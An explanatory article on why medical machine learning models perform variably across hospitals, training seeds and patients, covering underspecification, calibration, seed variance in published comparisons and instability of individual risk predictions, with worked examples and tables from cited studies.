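# Variable performance of machine learning in medicine and why it holds back clinical use

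## What varies when a medical model's performance varies

Machine learning in medicine means fitting a computer model to data from past patients to make predictions about new ones. Developers have built such models to find disease on scans, estimate a patient's risk of some event and, more recently, answer clinical questions in ordinary language. They usually report a model's performance as a single figure, such as the share of cancers it finds. That figure is an average over one group of patients, at one place and time, for one trained version of the model, and it can change considerably when any of these changes. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone and observe that very few prediction models reach routine practice. One of several reasons they give is that models are not fairly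 tested on the patients they are meant for. They add that anyone testing a model in different places and periods should expect different results.

An image classifier takes a scan or photograph and returns a score for each condition it covers. Developers often start with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, that has already been trained on everyday photographs. They then adjust the weights using medical images that doctors have labelled. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied a classifier of this type for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Its training images came from clinics in the United States and eye hospitals in India.

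A risk score calculates a probability from facts in the health record, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results. It may use a traditional regression or a neural network. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of scores for sudden kidney injury in hospital. Researchers fitted these scores by several methods to the records of patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003.

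Training first adjusts a language model's weights on a very large body of text until the model predicts the next word well. Further training on example answers and human ratings teaches it to answer questions. Testers then give it examination questions or simulated consultations. *TheraAgent* (2026) uses HealthBench, an OpenAI test set of 5,000 simulated health conversations, in which a grader marks each answer against a list of criteria.

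Developers usually first check a classifier or risk score with an in-distribution test. They set aside some cases from the same source as the training data, train the model on the rest, and measure its performance on the cases they set aside.

### The basic measures

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as a case study. This model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to data from 5,909 patients, and a later study tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

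To act on a probability, a surgeon needs a decision threshold, the score above which the tool flags a patient or recommends action. A common choice for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. At that threshold, the 894 women divide as follows.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (estimated risk 10% or more) | 414 | 164 |
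| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. At a hospital where only 10% of these tumours were malignant, it would drop to about 23%, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

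Two further measures need no threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. ADNEX did less well on this, as 23% more of the women had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Calibration can worsen while the AUC stays the same. For example, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the ranking of patients, and hence the AUC, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. A claim that a model's performance "held up" at a new hospital therefore means little unless we know which measure was used. Calibration is usually more fragile than the AUC when the place or the year changes, according to Van Calster and colleagues (2023).

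### Five parts of one score

Imagine that a developer trains the same model several times and tests every version at several hospitals. Each resulting score, say an AUC, has five parts:

*measured performance = overall mean + hospital effect + training-run effect + interaction of run and hospital + sampling error*

The overall mean is the average over all runs and all hospitals. The hospital effect is how far performance at one hospital lies above or below that mean, regardless of the run. It depends on the hospital's patients, scanners and working habits. For these reasons, *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) warns against assuming that its performance estimates transfer to other centres.

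A model's performance varies between training runs because training involves chance. A number called the random seed fixes the chance elements, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, and one may perform slightly better than the other. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained nine networks to detect pneumonia on children's chest X-rays, with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the AUC between seeds was 0.005 to 0.014 for the eight networks pretrained on other images, and 0.042 for the ninth, a small network trained from scratch.

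The effects of the run and the hospital can also interact. Say two runs both score 0.90 at the hospital that supplied the training data, but at a second hospital one scores 0.86 and the other 0.78. The second hospital is harder for both, which is a hospital effect, but it is much harder for one of them, which is the interaction. Their scores at the first hospital gave no hint of this difference. D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in the retinal classifier. Ten versions that differed only in their seed had similar AUCs on the standard test, but their performance diverged on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They call the underlying condition underspecification, meaning that one training procedure can return many models that score alike in-distribution and behave differently elsewhere.

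Sampling error, finally, is the luck of which patients happened to be in the test.

Radiology has long had a model of this kind for human readers. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, write the AUC that a radiologist achieves with a given type of scan as the sum of a mean, an effect of the scan type, an effect of the radiologist, an interaction between the two, and error. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning, though not to medicine. It trains two kinds of network with the same 30 seeds, tests them on many simulated maps, and splits the variance of the scores into seed, map, seed-by-map and leftover noise. The additive form is an approximation, since an AUC cannot exceed 1 and a hospital with few patients has a larger sampling error than one with many, but it works well enough for separating the sources of variation.

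In an ordinary in-distribution test at a single hospital, the hospital effect is the same for every score, so a developer cannot separate it from the overall mean. Any interaction at that hospital blends into the differences between runs. The developer can observe only the sampling error and, by training more than once, the run effect. Deployment at another hospital adds a new hospital effect and a new interaction. As an invented example, suppose the standard deviations are 0.01 for runs, 0.01 for sampling error, 0.04 for hospitals and 0.02 for the interaction. The variances of independent sources add, so the scores of different runs at the first hospital would have a standard deviation of about 0.024, from the run effect, the interaction and the sampling error. Across new hospitals, the hospital effect would raise this to about 0.047, nearly twice as much. A vast test set at the first hospital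 would remove the sampling error there but leave the larger figure almost unchanged.

Hillis and Schartz show that adding patients may not make up for having too few readers. They used data from a study in which five radiologists read heart-vessel scans from 114 patients to calculate how large a new study would have to be to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 between two scan types. It would need 170 patients with six readers or 213 with five, but with three readers even 2,000 patients would not be enough. They advise using at least four readers for any conclusion about readers in general. The same arithmetic applies to hospitals, so a test at one or two hospitals is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

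The scheme can include other effects. Performance at the same hospital may differ between 2020 and 2026, which adds a time effect, and it may differ between younger and older patients or between skin types, which adds a group effect. Each of these can have its own interaction with the training run. Language models also need a term for repeated answers, because most of them pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on a second try. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends drawing several answers to each question to average out some of this variation. Predictions can differ even with the randomness switched off. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) kept the weights, the input and the rule for choosing words fixed, changed only the hardware and software that ran the model, and still found predictions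 that disagreed.

### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a tool finds 45 of the 50 cancers in a test. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but it might have found 43 or 48 in another 50 patients with cancer. A confidence interval is the range of values for a quantity, here the tool's true sensitivity in patients like these, that are compatible with the data. By the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If the tool finds 450 of 500, the measured sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval is about 87% to 92%. Ten times as many patients made the interval roughly three times narrower. This matches the rule in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) that the width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

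How precisely a study can estimate sensitivity depends on how many of its patients have the disease. If 1% of the people in a screening programme have cancer, a study needs 5,000 participants to include 50 cancers, so a study that looks large can still leave the sensitivity very uncertain. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite a rule of thumb that a test on outside data needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer of the two outcome groups. Many studies are far smaller. André and colleagues cite a median of 62 test cases among papers on outlining organs and tumours at one large medical imaging conference in 2023. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that over half of the papers at that conference gave no measure of uncertainty.

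Small tests can also make a tool's performance appear to vary between hospitals when it doesn't. If one hospital's test finds 45 of 50 cancers and another's finds 41 of 50, the sensitivities are 90% and 82%, but a gap of that size can easily arise by chance when the tool works equally well in both. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) varied either the random seed that splits the data or the one used in training, and across 50 repeats the data split changed the scores more. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found marked effects from both, and from the choice of training settings.

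Retraining a model does not remove the variation that comes from the choice of test patients. If every run is tested on the same patients, an unusually easy group raises all the scores together, which is why the radiology model allows the errors of different readers to be correlated. A confidence interval does not cover the other sources of variation in the score. As André and colleagues point out, uncertainty about one trained model is different from uncertainty about the whole training procedure. The range in which performance at a new hospital should fall is also a separate quantity, called the prediction interval, and it can be much wider.

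### What spread is not

From here on, "spread" means how much a performance measure differs across hospitals, time periods, patient groups, training runs or repeated answers. A tool that finds 70% of cancers at every hospital has a poor average but no spread across hospitals.

A uniform fall in performance is easier to mistake for variation between sites, because both appear when a model is used outside the setting where it was developed. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of approved programs that look for blood clots in the lungs. Sensitivity averaged 0.91 and specificity 0.94 on data like the developers' own, against 0.89 and 0.88 on other data. These average falls could mean that every hospital loses two points of sensitivity and six of specificity, or that most lose nothing and a few lose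 a great deal. A buyer can allow for a uniform fall in advance, but if the fall is uneven, they have to find out how the model performs at their own hospital. D'Amour and colleagues make the same distinction for their retrained models, whose results under changed conditions were "not simply a uniform degradation of performance".

Textbooks split a model's expected squared error into squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. Variance here means how much the prediction for a given patient would change if the developer drew a new training set from the same population and trained again. It is high when a flexible model fits the quirks of a small sample, which statisticians call overfitting. Collins and colleagues show a closely related effect by fitting a model of death after injury to 500 random samples from one trial. With small samples, the AUC in the data used for fitting ranged from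 0.7 to nearly 1, though a model fitted to the whole trial scored 0.815. All this variation arises within a single population. The run effect is related to it, but the hospital effect is not. For example, the rule "flag everyone over 65" involves no training, so its variance in the textbook sense is zero, but its sensitivity will still differ between hospitals.

If a tool performs poorly on average, a hospital's decision is fairly simple, because the tool will probably perform poorly there too. The decision is harder if a tool finds 90% of cancers on average, more than the doctors it would assist, but 97% at some hospitals and 75% at others, and nothing in the published results shows in advance which hospital is which. An argument for using the tool is that more cancers would be found overall, and that doctors' performance varies too. An argument against is that patients are affected by how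 well the tool works at their own hospital, which may be much worse than the average. The question is when variation, as opposed to a poor average, is a reason not to use a tool.

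## Identically trained models that diverge at new hospitals

Underspecification is what makes the interaction of training run and hospital possible.

### A formal definition and a toy case

D’Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of risk, which is a model's average error on new cases. Let *F* be the set of all functions that a network could compute, one for each setting of its weights, and let *P* be the distribution from which the training cases come. The risk of a function *f* is

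*R(f, P) = average of loss(f(X), Y) over cases (X, Y) drawn from P*

where *X* is the input, such as a scan, *Y* is the correct label, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. Many functions in *F* may have almost the same low risk. With a small tolerance ε, we can write this near-optimal set as

*N = all f in F with R(f, P) ≤ lowest possible risk + ε*

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of *N*. An in-distribution test estimates *R(f, P)*, which is nearly equal for all of them, so it gives a developer no grounds for choosing between them. This matters only when their risks differ under another distribution, such as data from a new hospital with different patients and equipment.

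In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define the degree of underspecification using the largest group of models that all fit the training and validation data well but disagree on nearly every case drawn from elsewhere. The degree is the share of all possible models that this group makes up. To estimate it, they train several models at once, with a penalty for relying on the same features, and count how many they can obtain.

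A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has to decide whether a small image of tissue contains tumour. It can use two features, texture and stain colour, each of which either points to tumour (+1) or does not (−1). At the training hospitals the two always agree, and they are right 95% of the time. The model computes

*score = w × texture + (1 − w) × colour*

with *w* between 0 and 1, and predicts tumour if the score is positive. Because the features always agree, the score has the same value whatever *w* is, and every version is right 95% of the time. Nothing in the data favours one value of *w* over another, so it ends up wherever the starting weights and the order of the cases happen to lead it.

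Versions of the model can perform differently at a hospital where colour has no relation to tumour but texture is still right 95% of the time. When the features disagree, the one with the larger weight determines the prediction. A version with *w* = 0.6 therefore always follows texture and is right 95% of the time, while one with *w* = 0.4 always follows colour and is right 50% of the time. If half of all seeds produce each kind of version, the average accuracy is 72.5%, which no single version achieves. A larger test at the training hospitals would not reveal this difference, because the versions make identical predictions on every case there. The test needs cases in which texture and colour disagree. If a tenth of the test cases came from the new hospital, the colour version would score 90.5% overall and the texture version 95%.

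### Failures that every version shares

A small change to the example produces a different problem. If colour is right 98% of the time in the training data and texture 95%, with independent errors, the most accurate model follows colour whenever the two disagree. Every successful training run will produce a model that does this, and all of these models will fall to 50% accuracy at the new hospital.

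D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they believe to be cancerous. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information not in the photograph, so a model that ignored it would do worse on the in-distribution test. But the ink may be missing when the model is used, because the model is supposed to help doctors make the judgement that leads them to draw it.

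Retraining with different random seeds helps to tell the two problems apart. If some of the resulting models fail at a new hospital and others do not, the training data allowed a better model, but the developer had no way to identify it. If they all fail alike, the likely cause is the data or a network design that pushes every run in the same direction. Correcting a structural failure lowers in-distribution accuracy somewhat, but choosing a better model from the near-optimal set need not.

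Much simpler models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* a person stays infectious. Early infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.25 per day fits β = 0.5 with *D* = 4 and β = 0.35 with *D* = 10 equally well. By the standard formula for this type of model, about 15% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 36% in the second. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of *D*.

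### Experiments on genes, eyes, skin and kidneys

The best-known evidence from medicine dates from 2020, when D'Amour and colleagues took models built for practical use and made many versions of each, varying an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. They checked that the versions scored alike on in-distribution data, then compared them on a "stress test", which changes something that could also change in practice.

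Their largest experiment used polygenic risk scores, which are weighted sums of genetic variants, to predict the pressure inside the eye. Many variants are so closely correlated that they are almost interchangeable as predictors, so developers usually keep one from each cluster. The team built 1,000 scores by varying which variants they kept, using data from UK Biobank, a large British research database. The scores performed about equally well on British participants but varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20), so choosing the score that did best on British participants would have been little better for non-British participants than choosing one at random.

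The retinal classifier was tested on only 287 images from the camera absent from training, against 3,712 in the standard test, and scores vary more on small tests. The team therefore checked whether the standard deviation of the AUC across the ten seeds was larger on the new camera than the sample sizes could explain. It was, with a z-value of 2.47. Chance alone would produce a larger value about seven times in 1,000, so the extra spread is probably real, though the test does not show whether it is large enough to matter to patients. The calibration results are more worrying, because two versions with almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the fifth. A decision threshold that suited one version there could be wrong for the other.

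The evidence on skin is weaker. The team trained ten versions of a skin-condition classifier and measured how often the first diagnosis was correct for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between versions for some skin types than overall. To see whether small numbers of images could explain this, the team repeatedly shuffled the skin types among the images and recalculated the variation.

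| Skin type | Test images | Probability of so large a spread by chance |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Sampling noise alone can explain the spread for types II, III and V. Only type IV suggests a systematic difference between seeds. But with four comparisons, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and the authors call the result exploratory.

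The kidney experiment used a neural network that predicts, every six hours, whether a hospital patient will develop sudden kidney injury in the next 48 hours. It used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team trained 15 versions of the network, using five random seeds for each of three network types. They scored each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the positive predictive value at every level of sensitivity, and adjusted this score for how common kidney injury is. On data from the same distribution as the training data, the scores ranged only from 34.59 to 36.61.

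Staff usually order a broad set of blood tests in the morning and smaller sets at other hours for patients who worry them. The timing and choice of tests therefore carry information about risk, but they depend on hospital practices, which may differ elsewhere. For the stress test, the team shifted the records by a fixed number of hours, then also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Performance fell and varied more between versions, especially after both changes. Of two versions that differed only in their seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes than the other, enough to alter which patients it flagged.

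This test used edited records rather than data from another hospital, and some of the spread came from the network type rather than the seed. Still, it suggests that the dependence on timing was avoidable. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day performed just as well on in-distribution data.

### Tumour slides from a fifth hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS is closer to what a hospital faces when it buys a tool. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) included it in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic distribution shifts. Models must detect whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide from a breast cancer patient contains tumour. Half of the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Slides from three hospitals are used for training, those from a fourth for choosing settings, and those from a fifth for the final test. The team chose the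 fifth hospital because its slides looked the most different.

They trained the same network with ten seeds. The standard deviations in the table are in percentage points.

| Where the patches came from | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 |
| The fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 |
| The fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 |

If the results follow a bell curve, about a third of seeds would score below 64% or above 77% at the fifth hospital. The seeds already varied by 5.2 points at the training hospitals, so the 6.4-point figure that researchers often cite is not a clean demonstration of underspecification. Variation between seeds was lower at the fourth hospital partly because the team stopped each training run at the point where it did best there. Mean accuracy differed by almost 15 points between the fourth and fifth hospitals,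 which was more than the variation between seeds.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many kinds of model on the same slides. Among those with 95% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals, accuracy at the fifth hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%, the same range as in the toy case. But these models differed in design as well as in seed. Accuracy at the training hospitals accounted for 40% of the variance in accuracy at the fifth hospital, and for 39% after each design was averaged over ten seeds. Most of the range therefore came from something other than the seed. A developer who picks one of several equally accurate designs makes a choice with the same kind of hidden consequences, but this is underspecification in a wider sense than differences between two runs of one procedure.

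When models were then trained on patches whose colours had been randomly altered to imitate the differences between hospitals, accuracy at the fifth hospital rose. In-distribution accuracy now accounted for 77% of the variance, or 95% after averaging over seeds, so the designs differed less and seeds explained much of the remaining disagreement.

Some of the apparent divergence may also come from the small number of slides. The 85,054 patches in the final test come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set is effectively much smaller than it looks. Miller and colleagues reproduced the effect with everyday photographs by building large test sets from altered copies of a few originals. Accuracies on the old and new data were poorly related when each category had only one or two originals, but much more closely related when it had 100 or more.

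### Why the problem is not universal

The Camelyon17 result was an exception in Miller and colleagues' study. On most of the shifts they examined, in-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy on the new data very well. When they tested 1,060 models on a new collection of photographs and rescaled both accuracies, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variance. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98%. Accuracy was often lower on the new data, but the models that did better in-distribution generally did better there too. If all medical shifts were like this, a developer could choose the model with the best in-distribution score.

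This is compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found. Miller's models ranged from very poor to very good, and a line through such a wide range can fit closely even if models with the same in-distribution score still differ somewhat. D'Amour's team looked only at models with the same score. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with different random seeds and found that how much the copies diverged depended heavily on how the test images changed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs, 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them, and only 0.2 points on photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings.

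In a simple mathematical model by Miller and colleagues, the line holds if the shift scales all the random variation in the images by the same factor, but can break down if variation grows more in some directions than in others. A new stain or scanner plausibly causes the second kind of shift, since it alters colour far more than the shape of cells. Using a simplified network, D'Amour and colleagues show that a small shift can triple the error of one version and leave an independently trained version almost unaffected, because the direction of the harmful shift depends on the random weights. But they chose that shift deliberately to hurt one version, and differences between hospitals aren't chosen that way. Neither theory can therefore be used to estimate how often hospitals differ in a harmful direction, which requires tests on data from several hospitals.

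### Whether pretraining removes it

These networks are small by today's standards, and developers now rely much more on pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset. Pretraining could plausibly reduce the problem, because all versions then start from the same useful features. But the retinal and skin classifiers in the older experiments still had the problem, even though both had started from a network trained on everyday photographs. D'Amour and colleagues also retrained a larger classifier that had first learned from 300 million images. Across versions, the standard deviation of its accuracy was again 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. On the tumour slides, Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on everyday photographs did not make accuracy at the fifth hospital any easier to predict.

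Pretraining also depends on a random seed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and then adapted each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test. They differed much more on sentences designed to expose crude strategies, and on many of these tests the results depended on which of the five copies a version had started from. Two hospitals that adapt the same pretrained model therefore share whatever tendencies arose in pretraining, and neither can detect them by varying the adaptation seed.

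Pathology researchers now pretrain networks on tissue images, which should expose the networks to more kinds of stain than everyday photographs do. *Nanopath* (2026) describes a public benchmark for small pathology models pretrained this way, which had received 1,269 experiments by September 2026. Its maintainers retrain promising entries with new seeds before verifying them. A new leader must win by a margin of 0.006, so one entry that improved the score by 0.0041 did not qualify. The current scoring also rewards models that group tissue by its biology rather than by the centre that supplied the slide. The retraining rule protects the ranking from lucky runs, and the robustness score helps detect models that depend on a hospital's staining, but neither replaces a comparison of many seeds at a hospital outside the benchmark.

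### The effect on published comparisons

Seeds also matter for the research that hospitals and developers use to choose between methods. In a typical paper, researchers train a new method once, compare it with an older one on the same test patients, and report whether the difference is statistically significant. In *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023) compared a method with itself to check how often this procedure gives the wrong answer.

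The researchers retrained published algorithms for finding prostate cancer on MRI, finding pancreatic cancer on CT and judging whether lung nodules are malignant. They also retrained two that outline the prostate and the pancreas. All but the lung algorithm used nnU-Net, a common framework for training networks that outline structures on scans. They trained each nnU-Net algorithm seven times and the lung algorithm ten times. The three cancer algorithms were tested on scans from institutions that had supplied no training data, so the results include any tendency for differences between training runs to vary by hospital.

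| Cancer algorithm | Test cases | Mean AUC | Standard deviation across runs | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 300 | 0.895 | 0.008 | 2.3% |
| Pancreas | 361 | 0.903 | 0.012 | 3.8% |
| Lung nodules | 602 | 0.913 | 0.005 | 1.7% |

These differences are much smaller than those on the tumour slides. One reason may be that each algorithm already averaged the predictions of 5 or 20 networks, which reduces some of the random variation. Performance varied even less in outlining the pancreas, where the best and worst runs differed by only 0.2%.

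Pairs of runs were then compared by paired bootstrapping, a common test that repeatedly resamples the test patients at random and counts how often one model beats the other. Since both runs came from the same method, only 5% of the comparisons should have produced a p-value below 0.05. Instead, 26 of 174 (15%) did, and three fell below 0.001, about 17 times the expected share. The comparisons are not independent, because each run appears in several of them, so the rate is less certain than the count suggests. The excess arises because the bootstrap accounts for the choice of patients but not for random variation in training. The test can correctly show that one trained model is better than another, which can lead researchers to wrongly conclude that the method is better.

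Competition rankings can also change when models are retrained. Bosma and colleagues estimated that if every team in a large prostate cancer challenge retrained its entry, the winner would come first again only 38% of the time. The estimate assumes that every entry varies as much between training runs as Bosma and colleagues' own algorithm did. They recommend training each method several times and comparing the groups of results with a permutation test, which gave false positives at close to the intended rate in simulations. The drawback is the computing time, as training one nnU-Net ensemble took about 180 hours on a graphics processor.

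Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculate how large a difference between methods has to be before it is convincing. For programs that outline organs or tumours, they use the Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1. The usual squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B shrinks as the number of test cases *n* grows. They add a term for each method's variation between seeds:

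*SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B) / n + δ_A² + δ_B²*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores across cases, *r* is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. The authors set δ to 0.01, partly based on a retraining study of brain tumour outlines by Åkesson, Töger and Heiberg. The seed terms do not shrink as *n* grows, and by themselves they give a standard error of 0.014. Even with unlimited test cases, a difference would therefore have to exceed about 0.023 to leave less than a 5% chance that the ranking is wrong. With 1,000 test cases and the authors' values for *s* and *r*, the difference would have to exceed about 0.008 if we ignored seeds and 0.025 if we included them. The authors conclude that, for realistic test sets, only differences above about three percentage points are convincing.

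That threshold may be too strict for large studies. The estimates of δ come from test sets of a few hundred cases at most, where two runs differ partly because each happens to do well on different patients. The first term of the formula already includes some of this chance variation, so the calculation probably counts it twice. The authors expect δ to be smaller in larger test sets but warn that it may remain substantial within subgroups of patients.

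### One frozen model

A hospital installs one model with fixed weights, so the other versions that training might have produced never affect its patients. Bosma and colleagues write that what matters in clinical use is the performance of the trained algorithm, not the stability of the training method. On this view, random seeds are a problem for researchers who compare methods, and a hospital can ignore them.

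That is correct about what matters to patients. But although fixing the weights also fixes how well the model will perform at the hospital, nobody knows how well that is until they measure it. In the toy case, the hospital has bought either the version that relies on texture or the one that relies on colour, and the vendor's accurate figure of 95% applies to both. Teney and colleagues conclude more generally that, without further assumptions, in-distribution results cannot show which model will work elsewhere.

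The hospital can remove this part of the uncertainty by testing the exact model it intends to use on its own patients. The test measures the combined effect of the seed, the hospital and their interaction, subject only to sampling error, so the hospital does not need to separate them. In the toy case, 20 images would be enough to tell the two versions apart. The colour version would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, and the texture version would almost always do so. Real differences are usually smaller and take more patients to detect. A hospital would need nearly 500 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting that a tool's sensitivity is 86% rather than the advertised 90%.

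The test result applies only to the version tested. If the vendor retrains the model, even with the same method and data, the hospital receives another model drawn from the near-optimal set and has reason to test again. A hospital that trains its own copy of a published method also has reason to test it. A journal article could describe all seven of Bosma and colleagues' pancreatic cancer ensembles in the same way, yet the best and worst differed by 3.8% in AUC on the same outside patients.

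## Unstable predictions for the same patient

When a hospital tests a model on its own patients, it learns how well the model performs for them as a group. But two models that perform equally well for the group can give the same person very different risk estimates. Suppose each model predicts the risk of a heart attack for four people, two of whom later have one.

| | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
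|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Heart attack | 80% | 30% |
| Ben | Heart attack | 30% | 80% |
| Cara | None | 40% | 40% |
| Dev | None | 10% | 10% |

Each model ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75. Their average loss, sensitivity, specificity and calibration are also equal, because all these measures depend only on the list of predictions and outcomes, and the two lists are identical apart from the names. But doctors who treat everyone with a predicted risk above 50% would treat Ann if they used model 1 and Ben if they used model 2.

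In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) show how large the effect can be in real data. They used GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted a regression model to 500 of these patients and then refitted it many times on resampled data. The AUC hardly changed, with 95% of the values between 0.77 and 0.82. But for a patient with a 20% risk under the original model, the refitted models gave risks from about 0 to 80%. When the team used the whole trial, that range narrowed to 15% to 25%.

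### Refitting a model to expose instability

Riley and Collins (2023) describe a method for checking the stability of each patient's predictions in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, building on 1989 work by Altman and Andersen. The developer randomly samples the original patients, with replacement, to create a new dataset of the same size. They repeat every modelling step on this dataset and use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient. After at least 200 rounds, they compare each patient's new predictions with the original one. A patient's "classification instability index" is the share of new models that put them on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model.

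Riley and Collins distinguish stability in the average prediction from stability in individual predictions, which is much harder to achieve. In one simulation, they fitted 1,000 models, each to a different sample of 100 patients. The average predicted risk was usually between 42% and 58%, against a true average of 50%. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. Individual predictions still varied a great deal with samples of 385 patients, the minimum that a standard formula gives for this problem.

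The developer's settings also affect how stable predictions are. Riley and Collins fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to data from 752 GUSTO-I patients. With the software's default settings, refitting changed a patient's predicted risk by 4.7 percentage points on average. Limiting each tree to three levels reduced this to 1.9 points.

Other researchers have since applied the method to their own models. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* describes a model, developed on only 49 patients, that uses brain scans to predict whether a drug will work against a growth hormone disorder. On average, 26.3% of the refitted models classified a patient differently from the original, and for six of the 49 patients, most of the refitted models did.

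### Interval width and flip rate

Resampling the patients does not show how much of the instability comes from the random seed. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, therefore retrain models in two ways, either on a new sample of patients or on the same patients with a new seed. They define two measures. Let *B* be the number of retrained models and *p_i* the set of *B* risks that they give patient *i*. The interval width is the range of the central 95% of these risks:

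*width_i = Q97.5(p_i) − Q2.5(p_i)*

Here *Q97.5* is the value that 97.5% of the risks fall below, and *Q2.5* is the value that 2.5% fall below. The flip rate is the share of all pairs of models that disagree about whether the patient's risk reaches the threshold:

*flip rate_i = number of disagreeing pairs / [B(B − 1)/2]*

Suppose 70 of 100 retrained models put a patient above the threshold and 30 put them below. Of the 4,950 pairs of models, 70 × 30 = 2,100 disagree, so the flip rate is about 42%. Miller and Blume give the scale as 0 to 1, but with 100 models and two possible decisions the maximum is about 51%, when the models split evenly, so 42% is close to the worst possible. For the same patient, Riley and Collins's index would be 30% if the original model agreed with the majority and 70% if it did not.

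### How much comes from the seed

Miller and Blume first tested the measures on simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. They retrained each type of model 100 times, with training sets of 500 and 5,000 patients, and applied every version to the same 10,000 test patients. The models were nearly equal by the usual measures. Their average accuracies ranged from 72.4% to 73.8% with 500 training patients, and were all about 74% with 5,000.

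The table covers test patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, just under the decision threshold of about 53%. Miller and Blume fitted logistic regression with an exact method that always finds the same best solution for given data. They also fitted it with stochastic gradient descent, which is used to train most neural networks and takes many small steps based on randomly chosen patients.

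| Model | Training patients | Width, new data | Width, new seed only | Flip rate, new data | Flip rate, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, exact | 500 | 0.260 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| Logistic, stochastic | 500 | 0.240 | 0.083 | 28% | 6% |
| Two-layer network | 500 | 0.491 | 0.137 | 40% | 6% |
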